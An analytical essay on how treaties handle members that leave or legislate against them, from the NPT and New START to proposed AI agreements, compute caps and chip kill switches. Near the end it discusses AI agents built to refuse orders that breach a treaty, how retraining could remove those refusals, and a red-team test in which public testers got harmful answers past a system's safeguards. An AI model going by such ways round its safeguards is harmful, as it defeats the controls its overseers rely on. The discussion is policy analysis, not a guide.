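Most arms-control treaties let a party leave lawfully after a few months' notice. In 2023, Russia passed a law suspending New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the US, instead of withdrawing from it, and promised to keep to the treaty's limits. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, but it gave one day's notice instead of the required three months. Other governments have never settled whether that exit was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

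### What a withdrawal clause requires

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and say what the events are. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that the state makes this judgment itself. General international law may require it to act in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for checking whether it did.

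New START had a similar clause, which also required three months' notice. The US had to give six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. One proposed AI agreement also has a notice period.

In *NPT Withdrawal*, Bunn and Rhinelander trace the NPT's withdrawal clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That treaty gave the Security Council no role in a withdrawal. In 1967, American and Soviet negotiators added the requirement to notify the Council and give written reasons. Brazil objected that this narrowed the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. But unless a member vetoes it, the Council can act against threats to peace whatever a treaty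 says about withdrawal. The notice period gives the Council time to respond but does not oblige it to.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state can suspend a treaty, rather than withdraw from it, if the treaty allows this or all the parties agree. Otherwise it needs one of a few general grounds, such as another party's material breach. The US used that ground in 2019 to suspend the INF Treaty during the notice period for its withdrawal. Article 62 also allows suspension for a "fundamental change of circumstances", but the change must undermine an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Except in urgent cases, the state must give at least three months' notice on either ground.

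Russia had already suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, though that treaty had no clause allowing suspension. The US did not recognise the suspension, but this made no material difference to Russia's conduct, according to Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023). Russia formally left the treaty only in November 2023.

### Russia's law of February 2023

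New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's bases 18 times a year. The two governments also exchanged full databases every six months and notified each other when they moved missiles.

The two sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, well before Russia's law. When the US tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, complaining that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors away. It then called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes the US finding in January 2023 that both acts breached the treaty. The US held that the exemption clause covered specific problems at specific sites.

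Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. Both houses of parliament approved the law the next day, and he signed it on 28 February. TASS reports that the law lets the president decide when to end the suspension. Putin could therefore have ended the breach without another vote, so the law did not constrain the government as Iran's 2020 law had.

Russia also stopped the data exchanges and most notifications. It said it would observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired and would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. To resume full participation, it wanted the US to stop supporting Ukraine (Bugos, 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*).

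Russia's foreign ministry gave two legal grounds for suspending the treaty. It accused the US of a material breach, partly for exceeding the treaty's limits, and it argued that American efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia were a fundamental change of circumstances. The second ground is weak. Two of the treaty's American negotiators, cited in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie 2024), replied that aid to Ukraine changed neither the basis of the treaty nor the extent of its obligations. Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change caused by its own breach of an international obligation. Lawfare raises this objection because Russia had invaded Ukraine. The first ground could have justified suspension if the facts supported it, but the US disputed each allegation and no court had jurisdiction to decide.

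Putin also had a practical objection to inspections. Ukraine had struck Russian bomber bases in December 2022, and he accused the West of helping, so he did not want American inspectors visiting such sites. This objection explains less well why Russia suspended its participation in the treaty instead of withdrawing. If it had withdrawn, the US would have been free to deploy more warheads three months later. By suspending, Russia kept inspectors out while the limits on the US stayed in place. Parsie adds that Russia could use the prospect of resuming as leverage over American policy on Ukraine.

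### The American response

The US called the suspension invalid, which meant that the treaty still bound both countries. It answered with countermeasures in kind, withholding what Russia was withholding. US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four:

- From 30 March 2023, the US withheld its six-monthly data update.
- From 1 June, it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of missiles and launchers.
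- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and their aircrews.
- It withheld telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test.

The US told Russia about these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. The US kept to the limits on weapons, continued to announce launches and major exercises under other agreements, and in May published the totals for its forces.

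This was a careful use of the law on countermeasures, but it put little pressure on Russia. Russia had not asked to send an inspection team since February 2020, so it lost visas it was not using. After the two governments spoke in late May, an American official said Moscow had "refused to change" course, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. A threat to exceed the warhead limit would have been stronger, but carrying it out would have destroyed the part of the treaty the US most wanted to keep. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also defended the countermeasures as reciprocity, saying that Russia should not benefit from a treaty it refused to obey, and they did achieve that aim.

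Russia probably stayed within the numerical limits, but its compliance became harder to check. Satellites can observe silos and submarines more easily than they can count the warheads inside a missile. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The State Department later judged that Russia had "likely" not exceeded the limit in 2023. Parsie cites Matthew Costlow, who thought this judgement too confident because Russia had since fielded missiles that can carry several warheads each.

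### Expiry without a replacement

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had not resumed participation, and the two governments had already used the single extension the treaty allowed. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides observe the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered. DW (2026) reports that on the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one.

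The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) said that neither side had any remaining obligations under the treaty. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the US did. By July, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, was complaining that the US had confirmed it was ready to deploy warheads from its reserve and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role. He acknowledged that the US had not officially announced an increase in warheads.

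Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons. In early December there were still no negotiations on a successor treaty, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Russia's breach therefore ended only because the treaty ended, and the countermeasures had not restored any inspections.

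### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA until 1992. Inspectors soon suspected that it had secretly separated plutonium, and in early 1993 the IAEA's board asked to inspect additional sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing a US–South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

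The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council. Most members were ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China objected, and the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, which it refused to do. After talks with the US, North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect.

The dispute continued into 1994, and the US prepared for a possible attack on the Yongbyon nuclear site. Former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang that June led to the Agreed Framework, signed in October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and the promise of two power reactors.

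That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The oil deliveries stopped in December. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, as The Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal* recounts. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003).

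### Was the exit valid?

Kirgis thought North Korea had broken the notice requirement but doubted that this made the withdrawal void, because the requirement in Article X is worded as a promise rather than a condition. The withdrawal might have taken effect only after three months, or at once, with North Korea liable for any harm the short notice caused. VOA reported in April 2003 that Japan still considered North Korea bound after the three months had passed, because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure.

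North Korea's argument has a serious flaw because Article X does not provide for suspending a notice partway through. If it did, a state could give notice once, suspend it a day before it took effect, and remain free to leave on one day's notice for as long as it liked. The other parties would lose the warning that the notice period is meant to give them.

The other parties never ruled together on the argument, though they could have formally rejected it. In 2009 the Security Council demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). That wording leaves open whether North Korea had actually left the NPT. This matters because the safeguards agreement lasts only while North Korea is a party to the treaty. If it left, inspectors lost their treaty right to be in the country, and its later bombs did not breach the NPT.

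The UN Security Council imposed no penalty for North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT itself. North Korea tested a weapon on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council banned trade in major arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. It tightened the sanctions after a second test in 2009. Neither round stopped the programme. By May 2026 North Korea had carried out six tests and probably had dozens of warheads, and its UN envoy still insisted that the NPT did not bind it, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

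### What a member can take with it

North Korea got less foreign nuclear equipment from joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than one might expect. The Soviet Union had trained North Korean scientists and supplied a research reactor before the country joined. Bunn and Rhinelander say North Korea's plutonium came from a reactor at Yongbyon that copied a published British design and probably burned North Korean uranium.

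NPT membership gave North Korea time and legal cover. The treaty lets members produce plutonium for peaceful purposes under inspection, so having a reactor and its spent fuel was not itself a violation. The Yongbyon reactor began operating in 1986, after North Korea joined, and the fuel it used over the next eight years contained enough plutonium for several bombs. That fuel stayed in storage under IAEA seals during the freeze, and North Korea could extract the plutonium once the inspectors had gone.

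North Korea also gained from threatening to leave. RFE/RL described its conduct in 2003 as a repeat of the brinkmanship that had won it American energy supplies a decade earlier. The more firmly a treaty body presses a member, the more reason the member has to leave, and its departure ends the inspections the body is trying to enforce. Bunn and Rhinelander report that Iranian negotiators later hinted that Iran might follow North Korea's example if pressed too hard.

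The threat to leave the NPT was only one of the things holding the Council back in 1993 and 2003. China preferred negotiation, and its veto would have been an obstacle even if North Korea had wanted to stay. Negotiation also produced the 1994 deal, which froze plutonium production for eight years. The threat does not always work, either. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026 even though some Iranian politicians wanted to leave the NPT.

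A threat to leave is more credible when membership brings few benefits. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by the European Society of International Law, argues that if Iran left the treaty, its nuclear programme would be beyond substantive legal challenge, like North Korea's. That goes too far, since Security Council resolutions still prohibit North Korea's programme. But if another state left, the Council would have to adopt a similar prohibition, and any permanent member could veto it.

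### Making a leaver answer for its breaches

North Korea's exit prompted several proposals before the NPT's 2005 review conference, which Bunn and Rhinelander describe:

- France wanted states to remain responsible after leaving for violations they had committed as members. It also wanted them to stop using nuclear materials, facilities and technology acquired from others as members, and return them to the suppliers.
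- Germany wanted everything obtained through membership, including know-how, to stay under IAEA safeguards permanently. It also proposed that a state in noncompliance should not be able to withdraw.
- Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities wanted the Security Council to declare in advance that leaving the NPT to make weapons with materials or plants acquired as a member was a threat to peace. The Council would then authorise escalating measures against any state that did so.

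The conference ended without agreement on substance. The Security Council took up some of these ideas in resolution 1887 (full text in United Nations, *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for earlier violations. It encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment and material if the buyer leaves or breaks its safeguards agreement, and urged them to require that those goods stay under safeguards.

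Holding states liable for past breaches after a treaty ends adds little to existing law, because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention already preserves legal consequences that arose while the treaty was in force. A victim still needs a court with jurisdiction or some other means of collecting.

Export conditions are more useful, because a supplier can write them into a contract without asking the Security Council. They work best while the buyer still depends on the supplier. Iran's Bushehr power plant, for example, runs on Russian fuel, which Russia could stop delivering. Removing the reactor would require force or the host government's cooperation, and no supplier can take back what scientists have learned. Export conditions would also have done little about the reactor that North Korea built on its own.

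Germany's proposal to bar withdrawal during noncompliance would have dealt more directly with North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement would have stayed in force, and every later bomb would plainly have breached the NPT. But governments may hesitate to join a treaty they cannot leave when a hostile majority accuses them of a breach. Someone would also have to decide quickly whether the state was in noncompliance. If that decision fell to the Security Council, one permanent member could block it. Snapback avoided that problem for UN sanctions on Iran, but the parties had to agree to it before the dispute began.

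## What existing and proposed AI agreements provide

The EU can take a member state to court for breaking the AI Act. No other AI agreement, in force or proposed, has a reliable response to a member that legislates against it. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has not taken effect, noncompliance would lead to talks between governments. A British proposal for the G20 group of large economies has no agreed text. The most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI sets deadlines in hours and days, but the United States or China could block any ruling against itself or an ally. Other proposals would build enforcement into chips or AI agents, though a government could order its engineers to remove it.

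### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must adopt or maintain measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded on 15 May. The EU does not belong to the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that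 do. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Until then, a signatory that passed a contrary law would have very limited obligations to the others. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A single national law on AI would rarely do that, and the state can end this duty by making clear that it will not join the treaty.

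Suppose the convention were in force and a party let its welfare agency cut off benefits by algorithm, with no right to complain. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty stresses that parties must bring domestic law into line with their international obligations, and that the convention's references to domestic law do not excuse them. The other parties would then have these options:

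- They could wait for the state's report on how it applies the convention. The first is due within two years of joining, and later ones follow "periodically".
- They could raise the law at the Conference of the Parties, where all parties meet. The Secretary General must call a meeting if a majority of parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers asks for one, but a single aggrieved government cannot force one.
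- They could ask the Conference for a recommendation. Parties should take it into account in good faith, but it does not bind them.
- They could seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". Both sides must agree on the procedure, so the state that passed the law can refuse to go before a court or arbitrator.

Only the first report has a deadline, and none of these steps leads to a penalty. The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's principles. It can also restrict the participation of a non-member after the Committee of Ministers has cut relations with that state on similar grounds. But breaching the AI convention does not by itself trigger either measure.

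Each party must also set up an independent body to oversee compliance at home. A parliament that passes a law contrary to the agreement can weaken that body in the same bill. Weakening it would be a second breach, with the same limited consequences.

### What a government can do without breaching it

The convention leaves out much of what a government might want to legislate on. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It also generally excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, so a law allowing companies to train frontier models of any size would probably not breach it. The convention does cover ordinary policing, so it would apply to a law like Hungary's on facial recognition unless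 the government could show that national security was at stake.

Each party must also declare whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks in other ways, and it can change that declaration at any time. Norway chose the first approach and Ukraine the second. If Norway's parliament wanted looser rules for companies, the government could switch to Ukraine's approach by notifying the Secretary General, though it would still have to address the risks. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects the treatment of public authorities and private companies to the setting of the treaty negotiations, which included the US and ten other states from outside the Council of Europe.

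A party can withdraw without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so a government could be out within four months, long before most disputes would end.

The stronger remedies come from other treaties. People in Council of Europe countries can take a human rights complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind governments. This does not help people in the US, Canada or Japan. Agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states, so the Commission could in principle open an infringement procedure over a national law that contradicted the AI convention.

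The convention has had one ratification in more than two years, which suggests that weak enforcement alone has not been enough to bring governments in. This counts against an argument its defenders can make, that a framework treaty with weak enforcement attracts more members, who can add stricter agreements later, as the preamble allows for.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on one core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his proposed Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls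 for global action* (2026), he wants a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

Governments have not agreed on a text for the G20 compact, so it has no procedure for dealing with a national law that contradicts it. The G20 has no court, and its leaders normally issue joint declarations, which are not treaties. If the compact is a declaration, a member that legislated against it would break a political promise but not international law.

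Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. If Britain signs first, a later government would have no such law to repeal and could abandon the agreement by changing policy, without a vote in parliament.

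A political commitment can have serious consequences if another body enforces it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not legally binding, but a Security Council resolution allowed UN sanctions to be restored if Iran did not comply. The US and China could each veto a similar resolution on AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham needs both countries in any case.

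### A draft treaty with deadlines in hours

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

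The draft caps the compute used to train a model at 10^24 operations, slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval. Within 120 days, every party must move its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them. The threshold is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

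Scher and colleagues recognise that their methods for detecting secret cheating "do not prevent overt violations". For those they rely on export controls, sanctions and, in the end, sabotage or force.

A parliament could breach this treaty before anyone trained a model. Article IV requires each party to ban training above the cap and not to permit it anywhere in its jurisdiction, and Article IX requires penalties for prohibited research. Repealing either law would be a violation from the day the repeal took effect. The draft then provides for these steps:

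1. Any party can notify the state concerned, the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. It can also request a challenge inspection, and if the Council approves, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
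3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions.

The short deadlines apply to the accused state. The Council has no deadline for approving an inspection or deciding whether there was a violation.

Even five days could be too long. A rough calculation shows how quickly a large data centre could reach the cap:

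Time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the draft uses for counting. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in a little over two days, so the state could finish an illegal run before its explanation was due. A run of 100 times the cap would take almost eight months in the same data centre, or about 23 days with 100,000 chips, which would give other governments more time to stop it.

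Exceeding the cap would not necessarily be catastrophic, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level they considered dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors at the declared facilities should also notice a prohibited run, unless the state expels them, which would itself be a warning. But algorithms have improved since the draft appeared, so the same computation now produces a more capable model.

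### Who votes, and who can block

The Executive Council initially has two members, the US and China, though it can expand. All its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and the draft does not exclude a member from decisions about its own conduct. If the US Congress repealed the cap, the US could therefore block an inspection, a finding of violation and any measure that depends on that finding. China could do the same. If another country passed such a law, the US and China would both have to agree to act, so either could shield an ally. The other parties could submit complaints, but they would have no vote on the Council's response.

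The technical body can act faster in some cases. For example, it can order a pause in a training run that it is monitoring and finds worrying. But each Council member can veto its decisions too.

The US and China can also each block training, because any run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If either country refuses approval, AI development stays within limits as long as the state doing the training obeys the treaty. But if that state openly rejects the inspections, either country can stop the Council from enforcing the limits by refusing to agree.

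There is a practical case for the veto. A treaty without the US or China would not cover most frontier AI development, and neither is likely to join a body that could order it to surrender its chips. Each would also run its own verification programme with full access to the technical body's information, so China could learn of an American violation and respond without the Council's approval. This argument does not justify vetoes that protect an ally, because either country could give those up and still block rulings against itself.

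### What the draft takes from the chemical weapons treaty

Scher and colleagues base their dispute procedure and inspections largely on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They shorten one of the convention's deadlines but make inspections much easier to block.

| Procedure | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a request for clarification | Within 10 days | Within 5 days |
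| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Council vote against it | Goes ahead only if every Council member agrees |
| Suspending a member's voting rights | Two-thirds vote of the Conference | No equivalent |
| Taking a serious case to the UN | Council refers it to the General Assembly and Security Council | Council may do the same |
| Notice of withdrawal | 90 days | 12 months |

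The difference in the rules on challenge inspections matters most, because under the draft a single objection from the United States or China would stop an inspection. If a state passed a law contrary to the agreement, other governments would want to inspect its data centres to find out whether it had started training.

The draft has no way to suspend voting rights, partly because most parties have no vote. The US and China have votes, but suspending them would require their own consent.

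### Protective actions

Neither the US nor China can block protective actions in advance. Under Article XII, any party may take them on its own if it has credible evidence that a state is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is presumed to have this aim.

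Protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

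A law that funded a giant training run and set a start date would probably meet this test, but one that only repealed the cap probably would not, because the government could say it had no plans to exceed the old limit. The repeal would clearly breach Article IV, but the other parties would have no right to take protective action until they had evidence that training was imminent.

The legal basis for protective actions is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. Parties' consent on joining is a better argument, but the draft also permits action against states that never joined, and a government that had repudiated the treaty would say it had withdrawn its consent. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

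The Executive Council reviews each protective action afterwards and can respond if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. Because the Council decides by consensus, the US or China, but not a smaller country, could veto a finding against its own strike.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent, and caution that precedents show only that states can take such steps, not that the steps work. The strikes damaged the plants but also led Iran's parliament to end inspections. Force would be far riskier against the US or China, which have nuclear weapons, so protective actions are easiest to use against countries that are less likely to build superintelligence.

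### Leaving the draft treaty

The draft lets a dissatisfied government withdraw lawfully if it cites "extraordinary events", as the NPT also requires, and gives 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or permanently disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it remains subject to protective actions.

Scher and colleagues say this provision goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. It addresses the problem North Korea created when it left the NPT and kept its plutonium. But the provision depends on the state's cooperation, and a government that has just legalised large training runs is unlikely to surrender the chips it needs for them. It may prefer to stay in the treaty and ignore the cap, since withdrawing would require it to give them up.

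### Reputation and a four-month exit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how a treaty that caps compute should end. The example assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined and that some countries outside the treaty can still build substantial AI. In the most favourable version, members hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt training by withholding them. Finke works with the more pessimistic case, in which no member can stop another.

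Sanctions would still be possible in that case, but Finke expects little material pressure on the great powers. Their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputation, which would matter more if countries with and without advanced AI still benefited from trading with each other. Finke considers it uncertain whether they would.

Reputation probably deters secret cheating better than legislated noncompliance. Exposure would damage the reputation of a government that cheats in secret, but a government that legislates its breach has already accepted that damage. It may even gain support at home, as Viktor Orbán hoped to with Hungary's 2021 law. Reputation still has some effect, since British ministers admitted a breach of the Brexit agreement in 2020 but insisted in 2022 that their next bill was legal.

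Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A dissatisfied government might be less tempted to legislate against the cap if it knew when the restrictions were due for review.

A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but one company had completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four. That is relatively short,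 at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

The same construction time could help a member that wanted to escape the cap. The cap does not by itself forbid building data centres, so the member could start construction when it gave notice and be ready to train when it left. The 12-month notice period in Scher and colleagues' draft would give the remaining parties longer to respond, and the duty to surrender chips is meant to leave the departing state unable to train at all. But that draft would be less useful to a member that feared a rival outside the treaty.

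Finke's paper explicitly does not cover how to respond to a withdrawal that other parties consider inconsistent with the treaty. A government could exploit that gap by passing a law that lifts the cap immediately and calling it a response to extraordinary events. The other parties might consider this a breach, while the government claimed to have withdrawn, as North Korea did in 2003. A notice period protects the other parties only if the departing state observes it or someone can enforce it.

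### Chips that other countries can switch off

Some proposals would let other governments stop a violator's chips without a vote. Scher and colleagues' main draft already allows for remote deactivation, but it gives the decision to the Executive Council, where the US or China could veto its own shutdown. In their notes on withdrawal they describe three stronger options:

- **Mutual kill switches.** American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's facilities, and either side could permanently shut off the other's chips.
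- **Licences.** New chips would carry hardware locks and need continuing approval from several countries, which could stop renewing it.
- **Hosting abroad.** Countries would place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty.

A parliament could respond by ordering companies to remove the safeguard. If the safeguard is a kill switch, the government might disconnect or dismantle it before anyone used it. The other side would have to use the switch while the bill was still before parliament, which would permanently destroy very valuable equipment over a law that might not pass.

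Licences are harder to defeat, because the chips stop working unless the other countries act to keep them running. Engineers would have to break the locks, and a court order or statute would not make that easier. But the chips would keep working until the current licence ran out, and in 30 days, 100,000 H100s running at half speed could exceed the cap more than a hundredfold. Shorter licences would reduce this risk but make it more likely that a technical fault or an unrelated dispute would shut down legitimate services.

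Hosting the chips abroad puts them beyond the reach of the owner's parliament, but the host country could pass a law contrary to the agreement and seize the chips for its own training.

Such locks also have to withstand a government with physical possession of the chips. Scher and colleagues think a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. They want inspectors on site or the chips turned off until better technology exists. A government can expel inspectors by law, as Iran's parliament showed.

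Reliable locks would also raise a political problem. China or the US could threaten to shut down the other's data centres over Taiwan or tariffs, and a government might reasonably refuse to give a rival that power. Requiring several countries to agree on a shutdown would reduce the risk of coercion but make it easier for a violator's ally to block a shutdown.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

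Some legal scholars have proposed treaty-following AI, meaning AI agents that carry out their users' instructions but refuse those that would breach a particular treaty. If a government used such agents to run data centres or help train new models, they would refuse an order to exceed a compute cap set by the treaty.

AI agents that follow the treaty itself appear well suited to cases where a state legislates noncompliance. Unlike officials bound by domestic law, they would keep refusing to help breach the treaty after the law had changed. If a government depended on such agents for most of its technical work, having to replace them could delay the breach.

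The obvious weakness is that whoever controls the model can retrain it. A parliament could order a developer to remove the refusals or supply a version without them. Retraining would probably take far fewer than 10^22 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval. Other countries could therefore monitor every large training run and still miss it.

Refusals can also fail without retraining. Finke describes a test of an AI system with safeguards against harmful requests. During 3,000 hours of testing, no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people got them in all ten within five days. A government with its own experts and full access to the model would have a much easier task.

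AI agents would also need to know what the treaty means. A government that passed a contrary law would usually argue that the law was compatible with the treaty. If an agent accepted that argument, it would carry out the breach. If it relied on its own disputed reading, it could stop the government from doing something lawful. An international court could settle the question, but not quickly enough for a training run that takes days.

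In a country such as Britain, where parliament may legislate against a treaty, treaty-following agents would also enforce an obligation that judges could not. Critics could object that an elected parliament should be able to change its mind. Supporters could reply that parliament could still do so lawfully, because an agent that followed the whole treaty would accept new orders once the state had given notice and withdrawn from the treaty.

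## Which responses changed the law, and how fast

Governments changed four of the thirteen contrary laws below after outside pressure, which took between two and a half and twelve years. Britain dropped its disputed clauses within three months, but those clauses had not yet become law.

| Law | First binding decision | First material cost | Change in the law | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
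| UK Internal Market Bill, September 2020 | None | None | Disputed clauses dropped, December 2020 (3 months) | Deal on applying the protocol |
| Poland's law on judges, December 2019 | July 2021 (19 months) | Daily fine, November 2021 (22 months) | Partly rewritten, June 2022 (30 months) | EU withholding recovery money |
| Hungary's asylum rules | December 2020 | Lump sum and daily fine, June 2024 (42 months) | None sufficient by December 2026 | New government from May 2026 |
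| Hungary's LGBTI content law, June 2021 | April 2026 (58 months) | EU money withheld by December 2023 (within 30 months) | Main bans repealed, October 2026 (64 months) | New government from May 2026 |
| Hungary's facial recognition law, March 2025 | None | None | Police power probably unchanged (20 months) | New government from May 2026 |
| US Byrd Amendment, October 2000 | January 2003 (27 months) | Retaliation after a 2004 award (over 3 years) | Repealed, February 2006 (63 months), with some payments continuing | Drive to cut the budget deficit |
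| US cotton subsidies | 2004 panel ruling, upheld on appeal | Payments to Brazil, 2010 (8 years) | Partly changed, 2006 and 2014 (12 years) | New farm bill |
| US online gambling laws | 2005 (2 years) | None | None | US sought to withdraw its commitment |
| US bonus credits for American content, August 2022 | None, because the US appealed | None | None in response to the ruling | Congress cut other energy credits |
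| US chemical weapons act, October 1998 | None | None | None (28 years) | US destroyed its declared stockpile |
| Canada's Cannabis Act, October 2018 | None | None | None (8 years) | Other countries legalised |
| Iran's nuclear law, December 2020 | None | EU kept some sanctions, 2023; UN sanctions returned, September 2025 (58 months) | None | US had left the deal; war in 2025 |
| Iran's inspections law, July 2025 | None | UN sanctions returned, September 2025 (3 months) | None | War with Israel and the US |
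| Russia's New START law, February 2023 | None | US countermeasures, March 2023 (1 month) | None before the treaty expired (35 months) | War in Ukraine |

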